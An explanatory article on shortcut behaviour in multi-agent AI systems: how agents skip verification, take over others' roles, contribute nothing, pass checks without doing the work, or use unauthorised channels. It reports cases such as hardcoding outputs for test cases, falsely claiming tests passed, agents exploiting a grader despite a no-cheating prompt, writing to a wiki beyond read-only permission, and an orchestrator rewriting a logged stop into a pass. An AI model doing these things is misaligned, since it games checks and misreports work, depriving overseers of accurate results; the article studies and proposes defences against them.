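# Shortcut behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

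## What a designed workflow is and what counts as a shortcut

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work together on one task or act in a shared environment. Companies use such systems to write software, search the web and handle customer requests. The designer usually decides beforehand which agent does what, in what order, and which one checks the result. Agents often take an easier path. They skip the check, do another agent's part themselves, contribute nothing of substance, or pass the check without doing the work. This is called shortcut behaviour, and it is a problem for anyone who builds such a system or judges whether it works as designed.

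Some of these systems are large. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has reported runs with up to 300 agents under one coordinator and about 4,000 coordinated steps. An example with five agents is easier to follow and is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

### Five agents and 30,000 tokens

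An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and chooses again. The model on its own only turns text into more text. Ordinary software, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools and runs the actions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

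Now suppose that a company sells subscriptions, and that its billing software charges customers who cancel in mid-month for the whole month. The company gives the fault to a system of five agents. (A token is a small piece of text, of which more below.)

| Agent | Its part of the work | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads the complaint, splits the repair in two, assigns the halves and puts the finished halves together | 2,000 |
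| Executor 1 | Changes the code that calculates invoices | 10,000 |
| Executor 2 | Changes the code that pays refunds | 10,000 |
| Verifier | Runs all the tests and tries both changes together on sample accounts | 6,000 |
| Summariser | Writes a note telling the finance department whose bills will change | 2,000 |
| Whole run | | 30,000 |

The planner is this system's orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other four agents are subagents, which the planner starts to do one part each. A verifier checks work before the system accepts it. The verifier here is an agent, but it can also be a test program. The workflow is the steps, roles and order of work that the designer intended. Verification is a required step in this workflow because the designer does not allow the agents to skip it.

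All five agents can also read and write a notes file in the project folder. If Executor 1 finds that the tests use an outdated tax rate, it can add a note there for the others. Such a file is a shared record, as is a library or message board where agents see one another's work.

While the agents work, the harness keeps a trace, which is a time-ordered record of messages, delegations, tool calls, returns and stops. A trace includes both what agents wrote and what they did, and these can differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports at the end of its trace that it has booked a flight. The outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

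In many systems, including this one, the workflow exists only as text in the agents' prompts. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains that a language model chooses each action by sampling from probabilities, so an instruction to run the check before saving the change makes that order likely but not guaranteed. A capable model will follow a three-step procedure most of the time. It follows longer ones less reliably, and past some point each added rule competes with the others for the model's attention.

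### What tokens cost and what rewards do

A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Models read and write text in tokens, providers commonly charge by the token, and a model writes its tokens one after another, so long outputs cost money and take time. Zhang gives a rough formula for the cost of a run:

C ≈ Σ (Lᵢ · c_tok + Tᵢ · c_tool) + C_orch

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens that subagent i reads and writes, Tᵢ the number of its tool calls, c_tok the price of a token, c_tool the delay of a tool call, and C_orch whatever the orchestrator itself spends. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the billing repair costs 30 cents, including 6 cents for the verifier. The two executors run in parallel, so the longest path through the run is 20,000 tokens. If every token takes equally long and the tools respond at once, the verifier accounts for 30 percent of the waiting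 time, a larger share than its share of the price.

Agents do not pay this bill, so the saving affects what they do largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of text and then go through reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics and coding. The reward reflects only what the grader measures. If the grader for the billing repair checks only whether the final code works, a 24,000-token run that produces working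 code without a verifier earns as much as the full 30,000-token run. If the grader also deducts points for length or delay, the run without a verifier earns more.

Reward hacking is earning a passing score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Dharna and colleagues sort it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is wrong. Researchers training an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners rewarded it for points, assuming that points would track progress in the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the second kind, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that agents can exploit. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, agents exploited the physics to surf on top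 of boxes into the hiders' shelter. Fixing the first kind requires changing what earns the reward, while fixing the second requires removing the flaw from the environment.

The problem remains when a human is the judge. Dharna and colleagues also recount an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked as if it had a grip. Other verifiers could be misled in a similar way.

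Reward hacking and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. Zhang describes models that make many useless tool calls because each successful call earns reward. This is reward hacking, but it is not a shortcut because it uses extra tokens. An agent working in a company may also take a shortcut without reward hacking, by skipping a check when no grader is scoring it.

### Three marks of a shortcut

A shortcut is a departure from the designer's intended workflow that saves the agent work and that nobody instructed it to make.

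To show that an agent departed from the workflow, you need a statement of what it was supposed to do. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes a role contract for every agent, listing the actions it may take and the obligations it must meet. The billing verifier may read files, run tests and return a verdict, but it must run all the tests before returning the verdict. It breaks the contract if it edits the refund code or returns a verdict without running all the tests. Designers tend to think of the forbidden actions, but if they don't also write down the obligations, they will have a hard time showing that an agent left something out.

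"Cheaper" means taking fewer tokens, fewer tool calls or easier work than earning the same credit honestly. An orchestrator is responsible for the whole run, so for an orchestrator the comparison covers the tokens, tool calls and work across the whole run.

Behaviour counts as a shortcut only if nobody instructed it. This excludes cases where a user types "skip the tests, we ship in ten minutes" or an attacker hides such a line in a web page that the agent reads. Both can do damage, but the remedy for them is to control who may give instructions.

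Plain errors can look like shortcuts. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects fault reports from open-source projects, including a chain of agents that stopped after the first one and a manager agent that did not seem to delegate. Both failures save tokens, and a quick reader of the trace could mistake either for laziness. But the user who reported the stopped chain described it as a fault in one release of the software, and if the harness never calls the next agent, no agent has skipped anything. It makes sense to rule out a harness fault before blaming the model. Models also make genuine mistakes, such as running the wrong set of tests, which take as much work as doing the task correctly.

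A designer would welcome some departures from the workflow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a test problem about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and that the result was better for the user than the expected answer. This departs from the letter of the workflow but arguably serves its purpose, so it falls outside the definition. The airline might not welcome it, however, so the judgement depends on whose workflow it is. Cases where a step is simply unnecessary are probably more common. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) tested workflows by removing steps and measuring the effect, and found some calls broadly redundant and others safe to omit only in certain situations. If the billing verifier never finds anything when the repair corrects a spelling mistake on the invoice, the designer should change the workflow.

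Sabotage differs from a shortcut in its aim. A saboteur wants the refund code to be wrong and may put in extra effort to make it so, whereas an agent taking a shortcut would write correct code if that took the least work. Dharna and colleagues similarly note that agents trained on the dungeon game NetHack, which stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points, did not know that anyone disapproved. But an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to save work is also taking a shortcut.

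*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations, mainly covers unreliable agents and largely leaves out strategic deception. Shortcuts fit neither category well, because an agent that skips a step is often able to do it and need not be deceiving anyone.

### Five forms

The simplest shortcut is skipping a step. The planner receives the two changes from the executors and sends them straight to the summariser, and the run ends at 24,000 tokens. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the work of coding agents, found workflow-control failures in at least 15 of 32 reviews, including one jump from step 2 to step 8. That count also includes merged steps and edits made before approval, so the figure for skipping alone may well be lower.

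An agent can also take over another agent's work. If the planner writes both changes itself, it might spend 12,000 tokens in all, and the whole run shrinks to 20,000 because the planner has no assignments to write and no returned work to reconcile. When an orchestrator does this habitually, the pattern is called serial collapse. The loss is worse when an executor takes over the verifier's work, runs a few tests on its own code and reports the task as complete, because an agent is poorly placed to notice its own mistakes.

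Every role in a workflow can be filled while some agents take part in name only. For example, a verifier might skim the planner's description of the changes and return "looks correct" after 500 tokens. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running a test, trying the program on a concrete input or inspecting the finished file as verification, even if the check is narrow, but does not count an unsupported "looks correct". The common failures listed in *SwarmBench* (2026) include orchestrators starting helpers with overlapping duties, giving them no clear task, and waiting for their results but then ignoring them. Researchers use the term "lazy agent" for a team member that adds almost nothing and still earns credit, and "spurious parallelism" for an orchestrator starting useless subagents because starting them earns reward.

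Satisfying the check without doing the work takes more ingenuity. Executor 2 notices that the tests try three sample refunds, and writes code that returns the right amount for only those three customers. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faults in running computer systems, the typical exploit was to deliberately make a temporary recovery that passed the checks instead of a lasting repair. Many orchestrators make such exploits easier because, as *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out, they establish that an agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished, which is no evidence that its output is correct. If the planner in the example accepts any message containing the words "tests passed", Executor 2 can send those words without writing code for even the three sample refunds.

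The last form is using a channel or resource that the design did not provide. For example, Executor 1 finds an old folder with another team's half-finished repair and copies it, or the executors discover that they can read the verifier's sample accounts in advance. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports a real case in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had permission only to read the web but found a way to write to an obscure German wiki and pooled their answers there.

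These forms overlap. A 500-token response that amounts to "looks correct" is participation in name only, and it also satisfies the check if the planner waits only for a verdict.

### What "emergent" means here

Researchers often describe such behaviour as emergent, a word with several meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that people rarely use it for engineered systems, because the behaviour of those systems is designed. Here it means that a shortcut arises from incentives or from the interaction of agents, without being requested in any prompt. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe when they interact.

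A clear case of shortcut behaviour occurred in 2026, when Google DeepMind had 100 agents try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The system prompt forbade cheating, and the researchers had not set out to test for it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Clark reports that 9 percent of the agents exploited a flaw in the automatic grader and another 5 percent hesitated before joining in.

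Emergent behaviour is not necessarily new. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that all these models learned from human writing, so it is hard to separate what arises between agents from what they retrieve from their training. Human writing includes many examples of people cutting corners. For a designer, the origin matters less than the fact that searching the prompts will not turn up an instruction to take the shortcut.

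### When the answer is right anyway

Even if the billing repair works, the shortcut may have removed a safeguard. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which an airline agent had to cancel two of a customer's seven reservations. The agent cancelled the right two and received the full score of 1.0, but it never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. That requirement came from a plan that the paper's own tool derived from the task, so it is debatable whether the agent broke one of the airline's rules. The check is still sensible because tool calls can fail silently or return stale data. If that had happened here, the agent would have told the customer that the cancellations had succeeded.

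A step like this is meant to catch rare mistakes. Suppose that 2 in every 100 billing repairs contain a mistake that only the verifier would catch. Skipping verification saves 600,000 tokens over 100 runs, or $6 at the price assumed above. The result is the same in 98 of those runs, but the other two send wrong refunds to customers. Someone who inspects only a handful of results will probably see nothing wrong.

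Other steps exist for accountability. If an auditor asks who checked the refund code before it went live, the company cannot answer by showing that the code works. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) argues, a later check cannot undo a breach of procedure, even if the final action turns out to be permissible.

Some steps benefit people outside the run. If the summariser leaves out its note, every test still passes and every bill is correct, but the finance department learns of the change from puzzled customers. Executor 1 gains nothing by writing the line about the outdated tax rate in the shared record, but without it the next team to work on the billing code has to find the problem again.

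## Deciding which steps may be skipped and enforcing the rest

A designer should begin by writing down what would be lost without each step. In the billing repair, the verifier catches wrong refunds, auditors use the record of its verdict, and the summariser's note warns the finance department. The designer can test whether the verifier improves the repairs by leaving it out and checking whether the results get worse. That test cannot show whether the auditors or the finance department would be content without their documents, so recording the verdict and writing the note stay required until the people who rely on them agree to drop them.

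### Testing what a step contributes

*Learning What to Skip* proves that, without some further assumption, logs of complete runs cannot show whether a step can be skipped safely. The logs contain only what happened with the step in place, so they are consistent both with skipping it never mattering and with skipping it ruining some of the runs. This is true even of a verifier that looks nearly redundant because it approved 95 of the last 100 drafts unchanged.

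The researchers therefore ran each task in full and then again with one component left out, keeping the prompts and settings the same. Their main workflow has the same five roles as the billing example. They call a skip safe for a given task if

R_skip ≥ R_full

where R is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the grader gives the final answer.

They trained a controller on these paired runs, a small separate program that decides during a run whether the next component is needed. The language model stays frozen, so the agents learn nothing about skipping. The controller estimates the probability that skipping each optional component is safe, using the task text, the work done so far and signals such as whether both executors reached the same answer. It skips a component only if the estimate passes a threshold set on separate tasks and, in some domains, a fixed condition also holds. For programming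 tasks, both executors' programs must pass the visible tests before the controller may skip the verifier. If either fails, the verifier runs and the controller then considers skipping the summariser. Because the designer authorised these skips, they are part of the workflow and not shortcuts.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A task counts as lost if the shortened run did worse on it than the full run.

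| Tasks and component skipped | Correct, full workflow | Correct, with skipping | Tokens saved | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics), verifier | 65.2% | 66.4% | 25.1% | 0 of 250 |
| MATH, summariser | 65.2% | 65.2% | 18.4% | 0 of 250 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), verifier | 88.5% | 88.5% | 20.6% | 0 of 200 |
| MMLU (multiple choice), verifier | 73.0% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 1 of 100 |
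| MBPP (programming), first set, either | 69.0% | 70.0% | 28.5% | 0 of 100 |
| MBPP, second set, either | 63.0% | 63.0% | 31.2% | 0 of 100 |

Accuracy rises in two rows because a later component sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The tasks are short and the models weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to a long repair by a capable agent.

The lost task, a question about virus pandemics, shows how such a controller can go wrong. Both executors chose the same wrong option, which made checking seem unnecessary, but the verifier would have corrected it. The researchers found the same problem in programming. On the first set of 100 tasks, they skipped the verifier whenever the two executors' programs had the same structure, which happened 93 times and lost no tasks. On the second set, the same rule skipped the verifier 94 times and lost two tasks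 because both executors had written the same bug. A designer who had tested the rule only on the first set would probably have adopted it.

A deeper limit, noted in the paper, is that safety is measured against the full workflow, which may itself be wrong. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the full workflow solved only 12.8 percent of the MATH problems. It earned nothing on the rest, so every skip on those problems is safe by definition. A component can therefore look safe to remove because it is redundant or because it does its job badly. If the billing verifier misses most wrong refunds, removing it will tend to look safe under this test, when the company may need a better verifier.

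### What a check must catch to pay for itself

The next calculation uses invented figures. Skipping the verifier saves 6,000 of the 30,000 tokens in the billing repair. Suppose that 10 percent of the executors' drafts are wrong and that the verifier catches 80 percent of those, after which the executors correct them. Errors then fall from 10 percent of repairs to 2 percent, so each check prevents 0.08 errors on average. If p is the share of wrong drafts, d the share of those that the verifier catches, L the cost of an error that gets through and c the cost of the check, the check pays when

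p · d · L > c, or L > 6,000 / (0.10 × 0.80) = 75,000 tokens

At $10 per million tokens, that is 75 cents. A wrong refund almost certainly costs a company more. But if somebody always catches the mistake before it reaches a customer, and the only consequence is another 30,000-token run at 30 cents, the check costs more than it saves. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026), a paper describing an open-source coding assistant, argues that developers underrate this cost of starting over, because they often have to discard a cheaper model's work and retry. Sen bases this on experience building the assistant and gives no measurement.

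The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the verifier catches only two mistakes per 100 repairs, it rises to 300,000 tokens, or $3. False alarms raise it too. If the verifier also rejects 5 percent of the correct drafts, and every rejection, right or wrong, requires 10,000 tokens of rework, then with the original error rates an error must cost about 91,000 tokens for the check to be worthwhile.

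None of this affects an agent whose training penalizes token use but not errors. It does best by always skipping the check, even if a wrong refund would cost the company a million dollars. Penalizing errors changes this only if the penalty for each one exceeds the same 75,000 tokens. Someone also has to find the errors before they can be penalized, which was the verifier's job.

Averages can make skipping look better than it is. Suppose that one repair in 1,000 contains a mistake that only the verifier would catch and that costs $10,000. Skipping the check saves 6 cents per run but loses an average of $10. Yet a trial of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of containing no such mistake, in which case it would show a saving of 20 percent and no harm. The zeros in the table above need the same caution. According to *Learning What to Skip*, no losses in 100 tasks is still compatible with a true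 loss rate of up to 3.7 percent. An average gain can also hide individual losses. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, leaving out the verifier raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 82 to 83 percent, although three questions came out worse. In a billing system, that would mean wrong bills for three customers, who would not be helped by other customers getting correct ones.

A designer can check only some verdicts, such as those on which the agents disagree, but this can fail when agents share errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine agents that vote yes or no and all suffer the same failure, such as flawed evidence, in 10 percent of cases. If each agent errs 80 percent of the time in those cases, checking close votes leaves 7.93 percent of verdicts wrong, against 9.06 percent for the same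 number of random checks. If each errs 90 percent of the time, the wrong votes are seldom close, and checking close votes leaves 9.98 percent of verdicts wrong, against 9.41 percent for random checks. Choosing checks by how much error each is expected to remove lowers the figure to 6.73 percent, but in practice the designer would need a fair idea of the error rates to do that.

The timing of checks also matters. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier compares a coding agent's possible next actions at selected points in a task. When the verifier ran only in the closing phase, it covered 4 percent of the steps, and the agent solved 76.6 percent of the tasks at 1.29 times the cost of no verification. When it ran at every fifth step, it covered 21 percent of the steps, and the agent solved 75.0 percent. The difference is small, but the extra checks evidently did not improve the results.

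### Stating a step in the prompt or putting it in code

A designer can enforce a required step in two main ways. The designer can state in the planner's prompt that the verifier must approve the changes before the summariser starts. Or the designer can write the order into the harness, so that an ordinary program calls the verifier when the executors finish and calls the summariser only after receiving a verdict.

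*LLM-as-Code* argues that a program should handle looping, branching and ordering, and leave the model the tasks that require judgement, such as summarising a text. Looping, branching and ordering are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. A program runs these steps exactly as written, while a model carries them out by sampling. For example, if the task is to fetch eight web pages and summarise each one, a model in charge of the loop may fetch one page twice, omit another or stop early. A three-line loop in code visits all eight and calls the model only for the summaries.

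Small error rates also add up over a long run. If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability q, and the decisions are independent, it gets all n of them right with probability qⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per decision, about 61 percent of runs with 50 decisions are free of errors. At 99.9 percent, the figure rises to about 95 percent, so about 5 percent of runs still contain an error. The formula underestimates the success rate of real agents, which sometimes notice a missed step and go back. The paper adds that models tend to forget procedural rules first, such as running a style checker before saving, because following these rules requires the model to track its place in the procedure.

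The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. For the claim that models forget rules, it relies on two studies first released in 2023, which used models that are now long out of date. In its main experiment, agents operated a computer in three domains of the OSWorld benchmark. With the loop in code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8 percent of the tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1 percent for the same model with up to 100 steps. The difference is large, but the two set-ups may differ in other ways, and the score measures how many tasks were completed, not whether the required steps ran.

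The more recent *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents follow the required steps. It gave coding agents 358 tasks with instructions about how to do the work, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1 percent of the individual requirements and met every requirement on 19.0 percent of the tasks. The second figure is harsh, because a task also counts as failed when the agent gives up a minor requirement for a more important one, as instructed. The differences between kinds of rule are more informative. Across seven other models, agents met about 72 percent of the rules about dependencies and build tools but only 50 percent of those about workflow, which fits the claim that agents break procedural rules first.

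However, chance may not fully explain why agents skip instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of real software projects with 6,541 changes that agents made there. For most instructions, agents either complied consistently or essentially never did. If agents forgot rules at random, more instructions would fall in between. When agents never follow a particular rule, running them again is unlikely to help, so a designer should try rewriting the rule.

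### What happens when code enforces the order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested enforcement on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Each rule about the sequence of steps was written as a formal condition, for example that an agent may open an order only after it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order is theirs. Before any tool call runs, a program checks it against everything the agent has done so far. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different one. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 percent. With enforcement, both reached 100 percent, which the method guarantees if the rules are written correctly. The share of successful tasks also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6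 percent for GPT-5. Some of that gain is built into the measure, because a task counted as successful only if the agent had followed the rules.

A test by a company that sells such controls comes closer to the billing example. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, simulated a service outage in which the agent could pay a refund only after opening a ticket and offering the customer first an extension and then a credit. Each set-up had 30 runs. With instructions alone, refunds went out too early in 9 runs for a single agent with all the tools, 18 for an orchestrator with specialist subagents, and 5 for the company's own product. A program that blocked early refunds eliminated them for both the single agent and the product. The researchers did not test it on the orchestrator, which had the most early refunds. The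 program's effect on the rest of the job was mixed because some models did not recover after a refusal. Complete successes rose from 20 to 27 for the single agent but fell from 25 to 24 for the product.

Instructions are weakest when an agent applies them to itself. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the logs of nine pieces of work, across seven projects, that they had run under a workflow they designed. Nearly every control in it was an instruction. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator had to compare the project's files with the declared changes and stop if it found any others. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped the work in only four of those cases. In one of the others, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite the verdict as a pass. The script changed the wrong line, so the stop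 remained in the log while the work went on. Most of the undeclared changes came from file-syncing software or from Abdo and Brom's own requests, so stopping might have achieved little, but the rule did not allow the orchestrator to make that judgement.

Abdo and Brom borrow a useful distinction from earlier work between three approaches, which are persuading a model, giving it a strong plan and then trusting it, and using controls it cannot edit. Moving a rule into code helps only if the model cannot change or disable the check. If the billing planner has permission to change the harness's settings, it can switch off a coded check as easily as it can ignore a sentence in its prompt. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, handle this by keeping human approvals in a file that agents may read but not change.

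### The case against fixed steps

The usual objection to fixed control flow is that it is brittle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes enforced workflows as trading flexibility for reliability. A program that always calls the billing verifier will call it even for a corrected spelling mistake, and a program that expects two executors may have no sensible way to handle a repair that needs three. *LLM-as-Code* concedes that open-ended research may go better with a model in charge. Where the structure is known, it argues that code need not follow a rigid sequence, because a program can ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer. To avoid useless checks, the designer can also write an exception for spelling mistakes into the harness, so that a program decides when the exception applies, rather than the agent that would save effort by skipping the check.

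Instructions also do not reliably prevent useless work. The workflow that Abdo and Brom studied called for one review of each document. In the incomplete transcripts that survive from three projects, the orchestrator ordered 51 further reviews, 30 of them after a report that had found nothing serious enough to block the work. Those 30 used about half of the reviewing tokens recorded for these projects.

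Enforcement can also add cost, depending on the model. Dhruv and colleagues had agents translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++, with one agent writing and another reviewing. When only the prompt limited a writing phase to 30 rounds of model calls, agents often ran over, once reaching 67, but no agent exceeded limits set in code. With Claude Opus 5, the coded version was also cheaper, at about $1 per translated file against $1.18 and $1.88 in the two prompted runs. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the coded version was more expensive, at about $2 per file against $1.12. Sonnet 5 kept issuing commands that failed or that the program blocked, and each rejection used up another round. These prices are a rough guide, because there was only one prompted run with Sonnet 5 and the two versions differed in more than their limits.

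Code also enforces only the paths its author thought of. In the same coded loop, the reviewer runs after the writer unless the writer reports that the work is complete, which ends the loop at once. The writer can therefore avoid the review by saying it has finished. Nothing in the paper suggests that an agent exploited this, but a designer should look for such exits, since an agent trained to save tokens may find them.

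The most serious objection is that code can guarantee that a step ran but not that the agent did it well. The harness can force a call to the billing verifier, but the verifier can still reply "looks correct" without opening a file. In at least 10 of the 32 reviews in *AgentLens*, coding agents fell short on verification, for instance by running narrower checks than requested or by claiming that every check had passed when some had failed. The remedy is for the harness to do as much of the step as possible itself, for example by running the tests and reading the result instead of relying on the verifier's report.

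Even then, the tests must exercise the code being checked. Dhruv and colleagues deliberately alter each translated file to see whether the benchmark result changes. If it doesn't, the benchmark does not use that file, so a pass is not evidence that the file is correct. If the result does change, they test whether the unaltered file reproduces the original program's result. In several runs, one faulty file still passed every test. It was supposed to define four types of number, but the agents had written plain integers in their place. The tests passed because the rest of the translated code happened not to use those definitions.

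## Checking whether training teaches agents to contribute little

Whether a verifier does a real check when the harness calls it depends partly on what its training rewarded. Researchers increasingly train the agents of a team together and give the whole team one reward. A lazy agent then earns as much as the agents that did the work, and it may learn to stay lazy. (Agents can also leave work to one another without any team training, but for other reasons.)

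### One reward for the whole team

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the attempts. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a team, that means every token of every agent. When the billing repair works, a verifier's "looks correct" gets as much encouragement as the executors' code.

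A shared reward can still teach verification, but slowly. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, as assumed earlier, runs with a real check succeed 98 percent of the time and runs with an empty check succeed 90 percent of the time. In a group with four runs of each kind, all eight succeed about 60 percent of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. In the remaining groups, most of the failures are runs with an empty check, so training favours checking.

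A price on tokens can reverse this. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of small models with the reward

R = S · (1 − 0.25 · u)

where S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. Failed teams pay nothing for tokens, because otherwise a team that was going to fail would gain by quitting early. Now apply this reward to the billing repair, with an allowance of 30,000 tokens. A full run earns 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735 on average, and a run without the verifier earns 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.720, so checking wins narrowly. If only 5 percent of drafts are wrong, the averages are about 0.743 and 0.760, and training favours skipping the check. The break-even point is at about 7.7 percent.

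Zhang's survey argues that the signal also weakens as runs get longer, because one reward has to cover more decisions, though it gives no rate. Most of the academic methods it covers train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while Moonshot reports runs with thousands, so published results may overstate how well credit assignment works in large systems.

### Lazy agents before language models

The problem is older than language models. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of simple agents to cooperate in small mazes. When they trained one controller for both agents, it sometimes learned to use one and leave the other idle. They compare this to a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player is the better scorer, the other's practice shots lower the team's results on average. The weaker player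 learns not to shoot for that reason, rather than to save effort.

Their remedy was to estimate the team's future reward as a sum:

Q_team ≈ Q₁ + Q₂

Each term depends only on what that agent has seen and done. The training program fits the sum to the team's reward, and each agent then chooses actions that raise its own term. Agents trained this way did better than both the single controller and agents that learned separately. A plain sum probably suits the billing team less well, since the value of a check depends on whether the executors made a mistake.

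### How a reasoning agent went quiet

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of lazy language-model agents. It examines ReMA, an existing system in which two agents solve mathematics problems together. The meta-thinking agent plans, sets intermediate goals and reviews progress, while the reasoning agent does the calculations. They alternate, and each turn consists of one plan and one reply. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer.

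In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E, and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The meta-thinking agent then declared the task finished, and the reasoning agent repeated 2,520. After the retraining described below, the meta-thinking agent asked which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent identified both E and L.

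Zhang and colleagues measure a step's contribution by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the next output changes. (Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text.) They compare the probabilities of the possible next tokens with and without the block, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Blocking a blank reply changes almost nothing, and blocking a copied reply should also change little because the model can still attend to the original.

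Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, barely changed, with the untrained pair scoring 75.0 percent and the trained pair 74.4 percent. A prompt forbidding blank and trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6 percent and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it. Chance could easily produce these differences of three and six problems, so a designer who watched only the scores would have missed the change in influence. The paper also lists 78.4 percent for a fourth configuration that its text does not describe. This is almost certainly the full remedy, although the main results give its score as 78.6 percent.

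Adding a second agent lowered the average score across seven mathematics benchmarks, from 55.1 percent for a single agent trained with GRPO to 52.0 percent for the ReMA pair.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues blame a factor in ReMA's training objective. Without the terms that limit how far the model can move in one update, the objective is

J = average over runs of (1/T) · Σₜ rₜ · A

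where T is the number of turns, A is the run's advantage, and rₜ compares how likely the text of turn t is under the updated model and under the old one. The factor 1/T is there to stop runs with many turns from dominating the training.

Let Zₜ be the raw contribution of turn t to the update, before the division by T. The theorem in the paper takes two runs that start the same way and earn the same reward, a short one (S) and a long one (L). At a given turn, the sizes of their updates have the ratio

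|g_S| / |g_L| = (T_L / T_S) · (|Z_S| / |Z_L|)

If the short run has two turns, the long run has five, and their raw contributions are equal, the updates per turn are Z/2 and Z/5, so the short run's is 2.5 times as large. When both runs are correct, training therefore pushes the model harder towards each turn of the short one. Lazy runs do tend to be short. Over the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had consistently fewer turns than the others.

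The paper makes the same claim for two failed runs, that "the shorter one is penalized less", but the formula gives the opposite result. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the short run gets −1/2 and each turn of the long run gets −1/5, so the short run gets the larger penalty per turn. The proof in the appendix compares only the sizes of the updates, which do not show whether the model moves towards a run or away from it. The 1/T factor still makes training react more strongly, per turn, to short runs, whether they succeed or fail.

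This weakens the explanation considerably. If lazy and diligent runs succeed equally often on a problem, the advantages of each kind average zero, and dividing by T doesn't change that. If lazy runs succeed less often, their average advantage is negative, and the factor 1/T strengthens the push away from them. The factor speeds up a shift towards laziness only where short runs already do better than average, for instance when one agent can solve the problem alone and a second tends to add confusion. The limits on each update could change this result, but the theorem leaves them out too.

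### The remedy and what its parts add

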